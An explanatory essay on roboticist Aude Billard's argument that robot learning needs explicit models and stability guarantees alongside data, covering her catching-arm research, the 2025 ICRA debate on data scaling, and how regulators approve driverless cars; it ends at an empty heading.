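# Aude Billard on the limits of robot learning and the hype around AI and humanoid robots

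## Who Aude Billard is, and what she said about robot learning in 2019

Aude Billard is a roboticist who heads the Learning Algorithms and Systems Laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. She has spent her career teaching robots physical skills by example. She doubts an idea that has spread through robotics in the 2020s, that a robot will become generally skilful once engineers train a large enough neural network on enough data, roughly as chatbots became fluent through training on enough text. She thinks robots will also need better bodies, guarantees of safety, and explicit models. An explicit model describes how a robot, an object or a person behaves in a form that engineers can inspect and reason with, such as equations of motion. The question matters commercially because companies are building humanoids, robots of roughly human form, on the promise that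 they will learn the jobs their buyers have for them.

Billard received a physics degree from EPFL in 1995 and a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the University of Edinburgh in 1998, according to AMLD's speaker biography, *Aude Billard*. She worked at the particle physics centre CERN before her doctorate and later taught at the University of Southern California, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland*, a feature on Swiss robotics. In 2024 and 2025 she was president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. This professional body oversees 78 conferences and publishes 18 journals, according to EPFL's *Prof. Aude Billard President of IEEE Robotics & Automation Society*.

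She also has a commercial stake. Her official page, EPFL's *Aude Billard*, lists her as a founder of three companies. One of them, AICA, sells control software for industrial robots and is directly relevant to her argument. She founded it in 2019 with Baptiste Busch, Enrico Eberhard and Fabien Antonatos, according to Venture Kick's *Robotics startup AICA secures CHF 1.2 million in seed round* (2023). Busch told Swissinfo that manufacturers had been asking the laboratory to adapt its methods to their machines, which a university laboratory is not set up to do. When AICA announced a funding round of 2.35 million Swiss francs in 2025, it argued that simulators can now train robots in bulk but that getting the result to work on real hardware "remains a challenge", and presented its own software as a solution.

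Billard argues that a learned system needs a separate layer of control around it, and AICA, a company she co-founded, sells that layer. This gives her a financial interest in the view, though her group was combining learning with control theory years before AICA existed. AICA also benefits as more factories adopt learned systems, which gives her a reason to want robot learning to succeed.

### How a robot learns to pour juice

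In learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, a person shows a robot how to do a task. To teach a robot arm to pour juice from a carton into a glass, for example, the person guides the arm through the motion while sensors record the joint angles and the positions of the carton and glass many times a second. The person repeats this with the glass in different places. A program then fits a function to the recordings that predicts the next movement from the current situation. To pour on its own, the robot repeatedly measures the situation, computes the next small movement and makes it. Instead of guiding the arm by hand, the person can wear a glove fitted with sensors or control the robot remotely.

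In November 2026, several manufacturers were trying out a robot that uses this method. ICTjournal's *Une spin-off de l'EPFL dévoile un robot humanoïde qui apprend au travail* (2026) describes the robot, a humanoid called AIR from the Lausanne start-up Embodied AI. It has tendon-driven arms and learns new tasks from human demonstrations.

In reinforcement learning, the robot learns without a teacher. An engineer defines a reward, such as one point for every ten millilitres that land in the glass and minus one for every ten that land on the table. The robot starts with more or less random movements. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the network to make movements that led to a high score more likely. This can take thousands of attempts or far more, and with a real arm, someone has to wipe the table and refill the carton, or repair the gripper, after each failed attempt.

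Engineers therefore often run the attempts in a simulator, where many virtual arms can practise at once and nothing breaks. But a simulator only approximates how juice sloshes, how cardboard buckles and how a rubber fingertip grips. A network can come to depend on those approximations and then pour badly in a real kitchen. Roboticists call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. It can be large for vision alone, before the robot even moves. José António Bernardo, who manages research projects at the firm ABMI, described a network that detected 99.4% of its visual targets in simulation and 27% on the physical robot; several months of work reduced the difference to 8 percentage points. Those figures come from Le Fil Robotique's *Entretien avec José António Bernardo, chef de projet R&D chez ABMI Groupe* (2026), a machine-written summary of a magazine interview, so they are more useful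 as an illustration than as a measurement.

Both methods are short of data, a problem that the makers of chatbots largely avoided because they could collect text and photographs that people had already put on the internet. Nobody was recording the joint angles and contact forces involved in kitchen tasks. The many videos of people pouring juice show the path of the carton but not how hard the hand squeezed it. A recording of a human arm also has to be translated to fit a robot arm with different joints, which is hard to do well. Somebody therefore has to produce robot data on purpose, by guiding robots or by letting them try tasks themselves.

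### Catching a racket after twenty throws

*Catching Objects in Flight* (Kim, Shukla and Billard, 2014), a paper from Billard's laboratory, showed how much a robot can learn from a small amount of such data. The team taught a stationary arm with a four-fingered hand to catch an empty bottle, a bottle with some water in it, a tennis racket and a cardboard box. A person threw them from about 3.5 metres away, which left the arm less than a second to make the catch. The hand had to close on a particular part of a tumbling object, such as the racket's handle, and the water kept shifting the bottle's centre of mass.

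The group split the catch into smaller problems and collected examples for each. To predict the flight, they threw each object 20 times in front of motion-capture cameras and fitted a function

a = f(x, v)

where x is the object's position and orientation, v is how fast it is moving and turning, and a is the resulting acceleration. Adding up the predicted accelerations step by step gives the rest of the flight, and the program redid the calculation with each new camera reading. To teach the grip, a person closed the robot's hand around the object in various ways for about 15 seconds. At 240 readings a second that gave 3,600 hand positions, and a random 300 of them were enough. From these the group estimated how likely any given hand position was to yield a firm hold. They also estimated, from a systematic sweep through the arm's joint angles, how likely the arm was to be able to get there.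 The program multiplied these probabilities and chose the point on the predicted flight where the product was highest, which took about 0.2 milliseconds.

To teach the arm the reaching movement, someone guided it by hand through about 20 examples. The group then fitted a model to these examples, using a method that guarantees the motion ends at its target. They took the finger timing from a human catcher wearing a sensor glove.

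In the test, nine of 80 throws never came within reach. The arm caught 52 of the other 71, or 73%. Ten untrained volunteers, who stood beside the robot and used one hand without moving their feet, caught 38 out of 100. The comparison favours the robot, which had cameras around the room and had learned from earlier throws of the same objects, and the best volunteer caught 70%. Still, the robot had learned a fast and awkward skill from a few dozen examples per object. At the time, Billard was targeting the rigidity of conventional programming. Machines were often "pre-programmed and cannot quickly assimilate data changes", she said in EPFL's *Ultra-fast, the robotic arm can catch objects on the fly* (2014).

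Learning even beat an explicit model in one case, the bottle with water in it. Kim and colleagues compared their fitted function with the textbook equations for a rigid body, which predicted the flight badly, especially the rotation. The equations were a weak baseline because the group had approximated the bottle as a cylinder and left out air drag. But better equations would have had to account for the sloshing water, while the fitted function worked without anyone measuring it.

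The fitted function was reliable only near its examples, so a throw very unlike the original 20 could send the arm the wrong way until the predictions improved. Twelve of the 19 misses happened because the arm could not reach the chosen point in time. The group had modelled the task but not what the robot's joints could do, which they identified as perhaps the most important shortcoming. More throws would have improved the prediction of the flight, but the planner would still have had no model of how fast the arm could turn.

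### The 2019 review

Five years later, Billard reviewed the whole field with Danica Kragic, a roboticist at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Their paper, *Trends and challenges in robot manipulation*, appeared in *Science* in June 2019 and covered topics from robot fingertips to factory fences. Its account of what robots could do is now dated, but it is the starting point for Billard's later statements.

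Robots did well in factories, where engineers knew the shape, weight and material of every part beforehand. Robots could pick parts off a conveyor belt wherever the parts lay, provided a camera had a clear view. Researchers had taught them to throw, push, slide and pivot objects. They had trouble with transparent or half-hidden objects, and with fruit, vegetables and clothes. Cutting and bending were especially hard, because the object changes shape under the tool. No robot could easily wash dishes by hand, button a shirt or peel a potato. Robots had skilfully moved objects within the hand, but only "for very specific problems and in highly tailored environments".

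One of their examples, a robot fetching milk from a refrigerator, is similar to the juice example. The robot has no measure of the carton's weight until it lifts it, yet the weight determines how firmly it must grip, and too firm a grip crushes the cardboard. People adjust their grip by touch without noticing. Billard and Kragic observed that we can show someone how to do a task but cannot easily communicate the forces involved.

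They still expected a great deal from learning. Children need about three years to control each finger separately and another six to handle objects as smoothly as adults. Robots too would have to keep learning outside the laboratory to cope with the variety of objects in the world. Learning also helps where nobody has accurate equations, as is usual with soft objects and contact between surfaces. Their examples of what learning had already achieved included the catching arm.

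They rejected relying on learning alone, which they called "not a viable solution", because each source of training data has drawbacks. Trial and error on a real robot is slow and may damage it. Moving the trials into simulation helps only if the simulator is accurate. In 2019 simulators could not properly represent contact with soft and deformable objects, and they thought realistic friction and deformation might not come "anytime soon". Demonstrations can get a robot started within a few trials, but the skill transfers poorly to actions unlike those the teacher showed. For dangerous or extremely precise work, there may be no teacher.

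Billard turned to watchmakers as teachers of precise work. In an EU-funded project she coordinated, researchers compared experts with apprentices and found that the experts prioritized steadying the tool and directing the force over keeping a comfortable hand position. Apprentices were still trying out different grips, she explained in CORDIS's *Robots learning the art of human precision*. A robot that learns from demonstration can only be as good a watchmaker as its examples allow, so the choice of demonstrator matters a good deal.

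These complaints came from within the field. Billard had chaired the Conference on Robot Learning in Zurich the previous October, as NCCR Robotics' *Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL 2018)* records, and Kragic was an editor of the 2019 proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Robot Learning*. Billard has since directed the Robot Learning Foundation and the robot learning programme of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Unfamiliarity with the methods therefore can't explain her doubts. A sceptic could say that she made her name with small data sets and control theory, and has something to lose if large data sets make both unnecessary. That is possible, and it is a reason to check her arguments, which can be done.

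The 2019 arguments were that trials were expensive, simulators were crude, and good teachers were scarce. These reasons weaken as the tools improve, and they don't show that learning could never be enough. For example, in *Catch It! Learning to Catch in Flight with Mobile Dexterous Hands*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot with an arm and a 12-jointed hand on a moving base to catch thrown objects, entirely by reinforcement learning in simulation. They randomly varied the throws and the objects' shapes and sizes so that the network could not depend on any particular throw, shape or size. It caught about 80% of the objects in simulation. They then ran the same network on the real robot, which used only its own sensors to catch sandbags that people threw to it.

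The 80% was measured in simulation, so it should not be compared with the 73% from 2014. But the result does show that simulation can help teach a skill for which Billard's group had needed human demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about the cases that worried her and Kragic most. A sandbag is soft, but the task ends once the hand has closed on it, whereas a robot pouring juice has to keep hold of a carton that deforms under its fingers and gets lighter as it empties.

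## The 2025 debate on whether data will solve robotics

In May 2025, a public debate on the motion that data will solve robotics and automation closed the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Atlanta. Billard argued against the motion with Leslie Kaelbling of MIT and Frank Park of Seoul National University. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued for it. Ken Goldberg of Berkeley moderated. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the event.

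The speakers defended assigned sides. Each had three minutes to pitch an extreme position, then moved towards their own opinion while answering the audience and making closing remarks, according to *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, a blog post by Reinhard Grassmann about the recording. Grassmann placed all six speakers' own opinions somewhere in the middle. Billard's side was close to her published views, since in 2019 she and Kragic had rejected relying on learning alone. But she said some things for effect. When Rus told her opponents to read more papers, Billard replied that robotics needed neither more data nor more papers.

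That August, *Science Robotics* published a summary of the debate, *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). Billard is a co-author, but so are Rus, Tedrake and Garg, so it is not a statement of her own position. The abstract describes the disputed approach as "model-free" methods, which train generative networks on large sets of demonstrations and use them to control robots. The dispute in Atlanta was over this approach, and no one there argued that robots could do without data.

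### Billard's argument

Billard argued that robotics differs from language and vision, where scaling had worked, because real-world robot data is scarce, simulation is still limited, and tasks vary endlessly. She warned that a network trained on ever more examples, with no underlying structure, would therefore be brittle. The 2014 catching arm had shown this weakness on a small scale with unfamiliar throws.

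Billard answered the case for scaling by arguing that data should be judged by the new information it adds, not by its volume. Grassmann's post quotes her as saying "It's not the quality that matters. It is the differential", and then that new data is what gives new information. The first sentence looks garbled, since Grassmann has just summarized her as saying that quality makes the difference. She probably said "quantity", which fits the rest. A robot that has seen a thousand people fold a bath towel would learn little from another demonstration but a lot from its first fitted sheet. In the catching experiment, a small sample of the recorded hand positions had been enough. Billard compared this to teaching, where students need good examples more than additional ones.

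This is a good argument against collecting repetitive data, but a weaker one against scale, because it is in tension with her point about variety. If tasks vary endlessly, there is always new information to collect, and collecting it takes a large data set. It is also hard to know in advance which recordings will be informative.

Finally, she argued that data becomes understanding only through a model. She compared a data set to a library and each data point to a book. As Grassmann explains it, someone has to open the books and work out the general knowledge in them before applying it to a new case. Data "is insufficient on its own", she said, and what "may help solve part of robotics is the model". That is a modest claim for a speaker who was supposed to take an extreme position. Grassmann does not record whether she made it in her pitch or in the later discussion.

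### Does a bird know fluid dynamics?

Billard also discussed how much fluid dynamics a bird knows. She said the bird does have fluid dynamics in its brain, although "it is not written in mathematical equations", and insisted that it has a model "whatever it looks like". She said roboticists never discuss whether a model should be in code, ordinary language or mathematics. This exchange probably came later in the debate, when the speakers were giving their own views.

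This answer weakens her side's argument, because if a model can take any form, a trained network can contain one. A network that has learned to tip a juice carton less steeply as the glass fills has presumably encoded something about how liquids behave, even if nobody can find it among the network's numbers. Rus and Tedrake could then agree that data becomes useful only through a model, and add that the robot gets its model through training. Billard could instead reserve the word "model" for explicit models, which engineers can inspect. That would restore the contrast between data and models, but the bird would become a counterexample, since it flies very well without an explicit model.

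I think the disagreement that survives is about access.

The catching arm's function for predicting flight contained no physics, but Kim and colleagues had specified its inputs and outputs, so they could see where it failed. Builders may need to be able to do the same before they let a robot work beside people. On this reading, Billard's argument is stronger as a case about safety than about what a network can learn.

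Kaelbling described intelligence as a combination of data and priors (whatever is built in before learning starts) and asked what the right trade-off was. Evolution, for example, builds a great deal into a bird before it hatches. On this view, how much engineers should build into a robot is a matter of degree, and experiments can help settle it.

### The case for scaling data

Rus argued that explicit models fail outside controlled surroundings. Nobody can write down the equations for folding laundry or for working safely with a person on an assembly line, so robots must learn these things from experience. In her laboratory's test kitchen, volunteers chop vegetables, pour liquids and assemble meals while sensors record their joint and muscle movements, their gaze and the pressure at their fingertips. These recordings partly address Billard and Kragic's complaint that a teacher cannot easily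 communicate the forces involved in a task. According to MIT CSAIL, robots trained on them learn to recover when an ingredient slips.

Rus, however, thought that transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, were unsuitable for robots. She preferred networks with an internal state that carries over from one moment to the next, which she said need less data and energy.

Tedrake's evidence was a two-armed robot with simple grippers that had learned to core and slice apples. It adjusted its grip and cuts to each apple's size, firmness and shape. Engineers used to program by hand how a robot should recover from mistakes, but as Tedrake's team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover without such programming. He called this "what looks like common sense for dexterous tasks".

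This directly responds to the charge of brittleness, because a robot that has made a mistake is in a situation its plan did not include. It also weakens the argument from endless variety, since a data set does not have to cover every task if demonstrations of one task help with another. But MIT CSAIL gives no success rate for the apple slicing, so it is hard to tell how far the common sense extends.

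Garg argued that data was giving a common foundation to a field that had split into communities with separate methods. He expected that roboticists would "have to do a lot of empirical work" before they could do science again, and that insisting on models first would lead to "analysis paralysis". Engineers have also worked in this order, building sailing ships and combustion engines long before they understood the principles. Garg still favoured combining data with models. He described robots trained only on raw data that struggled with unusual cases, which a model informed by physics could have anticipated. Tedrake also expected the empirical work to lead eventually to simple models that explain what the networks do.

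Data has also become easier to collect. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a newsletter essay by a roboticist who used to favour planning methods, attributes much of the change to two designs. One is ALOHA, a set of inexpensive arms for recording demonstrations. A mobile version with four arms costs a bit over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. The other, UMI, lets people record demonstrations with a special tool, without bringing a robot to each location. The essay predicts that data will "eventually" solve robotics, but that human demonstrations will not be enough and robots will at some point have to collect data by practising on their own.

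Robots have already learned some tasks from more demonstrations when some experts expected them to need a better sensor. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of test tasks for humanoids told Scientific American that he had thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. But he said the company Physical Intelligence taught robots to do both using only cameras. Each task took hundreds of demonstrations by remote control.

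### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg published his own view in the same issue of *Science Robotics* as the summary. Goldberg's *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) compares the data available for chatbots with the data available for robots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language network. The largest reported set of robot data, which many people and robots had produced together in under a year, amounted to about one year. At that rate,

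time needed = data needed ÷ data collected per year = 100,000 years ÷ 1 = 100,000 years.

The result depends heavily on assuming that collection never speeds up. A fleet of 10,000 robots recording around the clock would produce 10,000 years of data every year and close the gap in ten years. If annual collection started at one year's worth of data and doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in the 17th year. Goldberg does not expect a 100,000-year wait. In an interview with Berkeley's news service, which The Robot Report republished as *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said only that robot surgeons and butlers would not arrive within two, five or even ten years.

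He also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of data as a chatbot. He suspects it needs more, because physical skill is more complex than language. But it might need less, since a chatbot's training text covers law and poetry as well as kitchens, and many robot systems start from a network that can already recognize a carton. Nobody knows the right number. Billard's argument that only new information counts also undermines his figure, which would otherwise support her side. If she is right, hours are a poor unit, because a hundred hours of folding the same towel may teach a robot less than one hour of varied housework.

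Goldberg considered two ways to get data faster. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computers cannot yet recover precise finger movements from flat images. Simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Simulation has since improved. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) introduced a public set of more than 10,000 hours of simulated robot data, covering over 200 tasks. This is a little over a year of data, which matches the largest real collection Goldberg knew of. Networks trained on it worked on real robots without further training, though the claim that it can replace real data is limited to "controlled conditions". This success is awkward for the data side, because a simulator is built on an explicit model of physics. An audience question in Atlanta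 had already brought out that synthetic data comes from a model.

Goldberg proposed combining learning with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can then collect data as they work. His example was Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines had gathered 22 robot-years of data in four years. He co-founded Ambi, so, like Billard, he has a financial interest in the hybrid approach he recommends. He accepts that learning without explicit models will eventually win, and disputes only how soon.

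### What robots could do in 2026

The best result for the data side came from a factory. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new vision-language-action system, a large network that turns images and an instruction into robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, described it as the company's most capable yet. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, it controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid called Apollo 2, while a second network kept track of the job. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and put them into containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report.

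DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. If the 96% refers to single brackets, the robot failed on one in 25. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and Goldberg's totals work out to roughly 500 packages an hour, so they fail around 1% of the time or less. Park had warned in Atlanta that even a system that handles more than 99% of cases can do real damage in the rest. The factory trial was also a weak test of Billard's point about variety, since the robot handled known parts in a known place. Robots could already pick parts off conveyor belts in 2019, so the advance is that a humanoid did the job with a general-purpose learned system.

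DeepMind also tested the system on more than 200 tasks in the lab, including tying bows on gift boxes and serving food with tongs. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the task type. Without the baseline rates, it is unclear whether a 100% rise means going from 40% to 80% or from 5% to 10%. The previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, screwed in a light bulb with a five-fingered hand in 36% of attempts and tied a rubbish bag in 44%, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

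In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested variety much more directly. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then has to do the same task in its own surroundings, at one of four levels of difference from the video. If the person steeps a tea bag, the robot may find the same scene, a tea bag in a different place, loose tea leaves, or only matcha powder, which it has to stir in instead of steeping. They trained nine existing systems on up to 45 tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each.

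On tasks outside the training set, with no robot demonstrations to learn from, the best system in simulation succeeded 13% of the time. The best on real robots succeeded 29% of the time, as judged by people watching the recordings. Both figures cover all four levels together. With ten demonstrations of each new task, the best system in simulation reached 85%. Nearly all the systems learned better from those demonstrations when they had trained on more tasks beforehand.

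Even with ten demonstrations, four systems on real robots averaged about 40% on the first three levels and 29% on the last and hardest, where they had to reach the same goal by using a different object in a different way. Zhou and colleagues concluded that scaling alone is unlikely to teach robots to understand what a demonstrator is trying to achieve. That supports Billard, but people who believe in scaling would consider 45 tasks a small training set, and the group trained only the part of each network that produces movements. The benchmark shows that these systems do not generalize well to new tasks, though its results don't cover training on a thousand times more data.

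Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general-purpose language models, designed mainly for text and images, control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each task five times, could keep the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It succeeded in every attempt at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

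Goldberg had asked in Atlanta whether the future of robotics would be written in code or in data. In this test, a network trained on vast amounts of data wrote code to control a robot, so the answer was both. The result weakens the assumption that a robot needs its own 100,000 years of recordings, since much of what it needs to know may already be in text and pictures. But the failures were in the kind of work that Billard and Kragic had found difficult in 2019. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished an attempt with even one piece of laundry in the washing machine. The test also took place in simulation, so it doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap.

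Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this division of labour on a real humanoid. They connected GPT Astra to a memory of the room and a library of skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The robot tidied a new kitchen with no training data from it, gathering up coffee bags and throwing out spoiled cartons. The language model decided what to do next, but it relied on movement skills that the researchers had supplied.

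## Why Billard wants explicit models and safety guarantees

A month after the Atlanta debate, Billard made a fuller case in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *A Roadmap for AI in Robotics* (2025) reviews what AI has done for robots since the 1990s and proposes what researchers should work on next. Billard led the writing, and ten other roboticists contributed, including Albu-Schaeffer, Kragic and Goldberg. The paper presents a joint position, though they may not all hold it in the same form. Goldberg wrote two months later that learning without explicit models will eventually win, so he presumably sees the roadmap's advice as temporary.

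In the abstract for her *Distinguished Lecture* at the University of Edinburgh, her old university, Billard herself wrote that learning methods "must be accompanied with explicit guarantees on the learned model" before people can deploy them effectively. Her interview on the control theory podcast inControl, *ep20* (2024), also covered combining machine learning with control theory.

### Why success at Go may not carry over

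The roadmap's preprint, *Which AI for robotics?* (2025), starts from the board game Go. Conventional programs never mastered it, but a deep network overtook the best human players after playing billions of games against itself. Repeating that success in robotics is harder, though Billard and her co-authors understand why people expect it. A robot can find itself in far more situations than a Go program, its training data is expensive, and it has to be safe, whereas a Go program can lose without hurting anyone.

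The first two points are familiar from the Atlanta debate, but safety is a separate problem. More training may make failures rarer, but engineers still won't know when the next one will come. The roadmap warns that a system built only on learning will fail in ways that people can neither predict nor fully explain, much as chatbots sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. If a robot arm hits a nurse, the hospital will want to know why, and whether it will happen again. Billard and colleagues conclude that no regulator would approve such robots for work near people until engineers can predict their behaviour and correct their failures, which they consider impossible at present with learning alone.

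They also argue that a robot needs explicit models of its own actions to reason about the consequences. Their example is a laboratory robot that pours chemicals and has to know what happens when an acid mixes with a base. With an explicit model, it could work out beforehand that mixing half a litre each of hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, both at two moles per litre, releases about 57 kilojoules and warms the mixture by roughly 14 °C. Like the bird in Atlanta, the robot could have this knowledge in some other form, but someone can check an explicit model before the robot pours.

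### What a guarantee is

Billard's own research shows what she means by a guarantee. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a saucer. Let e be the position of the hand measured from the target, so that e = 0 when the hand has arrived. A simple controller sets the hand's velocity by the rule

de/dt = Ae

where A is a matrix, a square table of numbers. The squared distance to the target is e·e, and under this rule it changes at the rate

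d(e·e)/dt = eᵀ(A + Aᵀ)e

where Aᵀ, the transpose, is A with its rows and columns swapped. If the right-hand side is negative for every e except zero, the matrix A + Aᵀ is "negative definite". The distance then shrinks at every moment, wherever the hand starts.

For motion on a flat table, take

A = [[-1, -0.5], [0.5, -1]]

A + Aᵀ = [[-2, 0], [0, -2]]

The squared distance then falls at a rate of twice its current value, which means that

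distance after t seconds = starting distance × exp(-t).

Suppose someone bumps the arm and pushes the hand 20 cm away from the target. The hand starts back at 20 cm per second and also drifts sideways at 10 cm per second, so it follows a curve. It is 7.4 cm away after one second, 2.7 cm after two and 1.0 cm after three. It never fully reaches the target, but after ten seconds the gap is about a hundredth of a millimetre. The same calculation works wherever on the table the hand is pushed, so nobody has to test each push beforehand. A network trained on examples of recovering from pushes offers no such guarantee for pushes it hasn't seen.

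### How a robot can learn a motion and keep the guarantee

People's movements usually curve in ways that a single matrix cannot reproduce. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011), in *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, therefore blended several:

de/dt = h₁(e)A₁e + h₂(e)A₂e + …

The weights h₁, h₂ and so on are positive and add up to 1. They vary with the position of the hand, so one matrix can dominate at the start of a motion and another near the end.

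Blending can ruin a guarantee, as their example of two matrices shows:

A₁ = [[-1, -10], [1, -1]]

A₂ = [[-1, 1], [-10, -1]]

Each of these on its own brings the hand to the target, in a long, thin spiral that moves away from the target for part of each turn. Averaging the two gives [[-1, -4.5], [-4.5, -1]]. A hand displaced along one of the diagonals then moves away from the target, and its distance grows about 33-fold every second. Billard, Mirrazavi and Figueroa warn students in their course slides, *Learning and adaptive control for robots* (2022), that the stability of such nonlinear motions is hard to assess. Engineers traditionally approximated the motion with a simpler one near a single point, estimated its stability numerically, or solved special cases.

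The 2011 solution required the sum of each matrix in the blend and its transpose to be negative definite. Each term then shrinks the distance by itself, so any mixture of them does too. During training, a program searches for the matrices and weights that best fit the demonstrations while meeting this condition, even if others would fit more closely.

In Khansari-Zadeh and Billard's tests, guaranteeing that the motion would reach its target sacrificed little accuracy. They used six demonstrations to teach a small industrial arm to put blocks into a container, and four to teach it to put a cup on a saucer. When they moved the saucer two seconds into the motion, the arm changed course at once. On 20 handwriting motions, their method was about as accurate as two of the three standard methods they compared it with. The third was more accurate but had to store every data point. None of the three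 could guarantee arrival, and in an example with three demonstrations, all of them produced motions that ended in the wrong place from some starting points.

The condition rules out some useful movements. If the distance to the target has to shrink at every moment, the hand can't back away first, for instance to get round a kettle. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard acknowledged that their condition might be too strict for some complex motions.

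### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers the hand's motion towards the robot's estimate of the target's position. If a faulty camera reading puts the saucer 5 cm too far to the left, the arm is guaranteed to end up 5 cm to the left of the saucer. If the cup slips out of the fingers, the hand still moves to the target without it. If a person leans into the path, the rule still drives the hand towards the target. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard were still working on how to handle obstacles and the robot's joint limits, and they positioned the blocks so that they were easy to grasp. They also assumed that a separate controller would turn the desired motion into suitable motor commands.

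The proof also doesn't guarantee that the hand will take a sensible route, only that it will arrive. In one test the arm started to the left of the container, where it had no demonstrations to learn from, and it went round the container and came in from the right. Adding demonstrations from the left fixed the problem.

A guarantee that a robot will eventually reach its target is also of limited use when there is a deadline. Most of the catching arm's misses in 2014 happened because it could not get to the right place in time.

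The 2011 guarantee is therefore weakest around people, where the roadmap identifies the most danger. No equation predicts what a cook will do next. The roadmap calls for robots with a theory of mind, meaning a model of what a person may do and how that person might interpret the robot's behaviour. But according to the roadmap, such a model can quickly become more complicated than the model of the robot itself.

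They therefore recommend combining learning and control theory in more ways. Engineers can penalize a network during training whenever it breaks a stability condition, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, as the 2011 method does. They can also restrict a network's estimate of an object's mass or stiffness to plausible values. A conventional controller can generate examples of walking at many speeds for a reinforcement learning system to imitate, or a network can propose a grasp that a conventional algorithm then refines. For a drone with flapping wings, learning could improve the model of the airflow while control theory keeps the drone stable.

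Billard and colleagues cite evidence that such combinations can speed up learning and make the result safer and more robust. That is a good reason to use them, but it does not show that learning alone must fail. In the same roadmap, they credit reinforcement learning with notable successes in walking and flying robots.

### Do regulators insist on guarantees?

The claim about regulators is easier to test because driverless cars already operate among pedestrians. The roadmap mentions pilots in certain cities, which have since grown into a large business. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

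The safety evidence for these cars is statistical, so it doesn't prove what a car will do in a given situation. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

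Regulators have not asked for such a proof. In June 2026, a United Nations body adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles. They require manufacturers to have their safety processes audited, test credibly, monitor their vehicles in service and provide structured evidence that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Lawyers call this kind of evidence a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a safety case is an argument that a vehicle is safe enough, and that the rules set no single required performance score.

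California also requires at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one for ordinary cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). At the human crash rate in the independent study, a driver would average 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles, and about four in five drivers would have none. Completing one of these phases without a crash is therefore weak evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver.

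So regulators do approve systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, but Waymo's cars are a poor example of learning alone. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo warns that a single network going straight from camera images to steering risks "black box failures". The company adds a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject it. Billard recommends something close to this, although Waymo's checking system itself uses AI and does not prove that the car is safe. Waymo also agrees with her opponents on one point, since it prefers a few large networks that learn from data what matters over many small modules built on "brittle human priors".

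The checks have not prevented every failure. Curry (2026) reported in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that Waymo recalled its software in June 2026 after 13 incidents in construction zones. Its cars began returning to freeways in late July. On November 5 three of them drove into an active construction closure near San Francisco, and six days later California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. A rule against entering closed lanes only helps if the car recognizes that the lane is closed. The faulty camera reading in the cup example shows the same weakness.

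The roadmap was wrong if it meant that regulators would require proof before approving a robot. It was more accurate about failures, because California is keeping the ban until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

A household robot may also be harder to approve on statistical evidence than a self-driving car. A car company can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers, but nobody keeps a comparable accident rate for people doing chores such as unloading a dishwasher. A robot that does hundreds of jobs would need evidence about each one, or a convincing argument that success at some jobs predicts safety at the rest.

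### The 2019 debate on regulation

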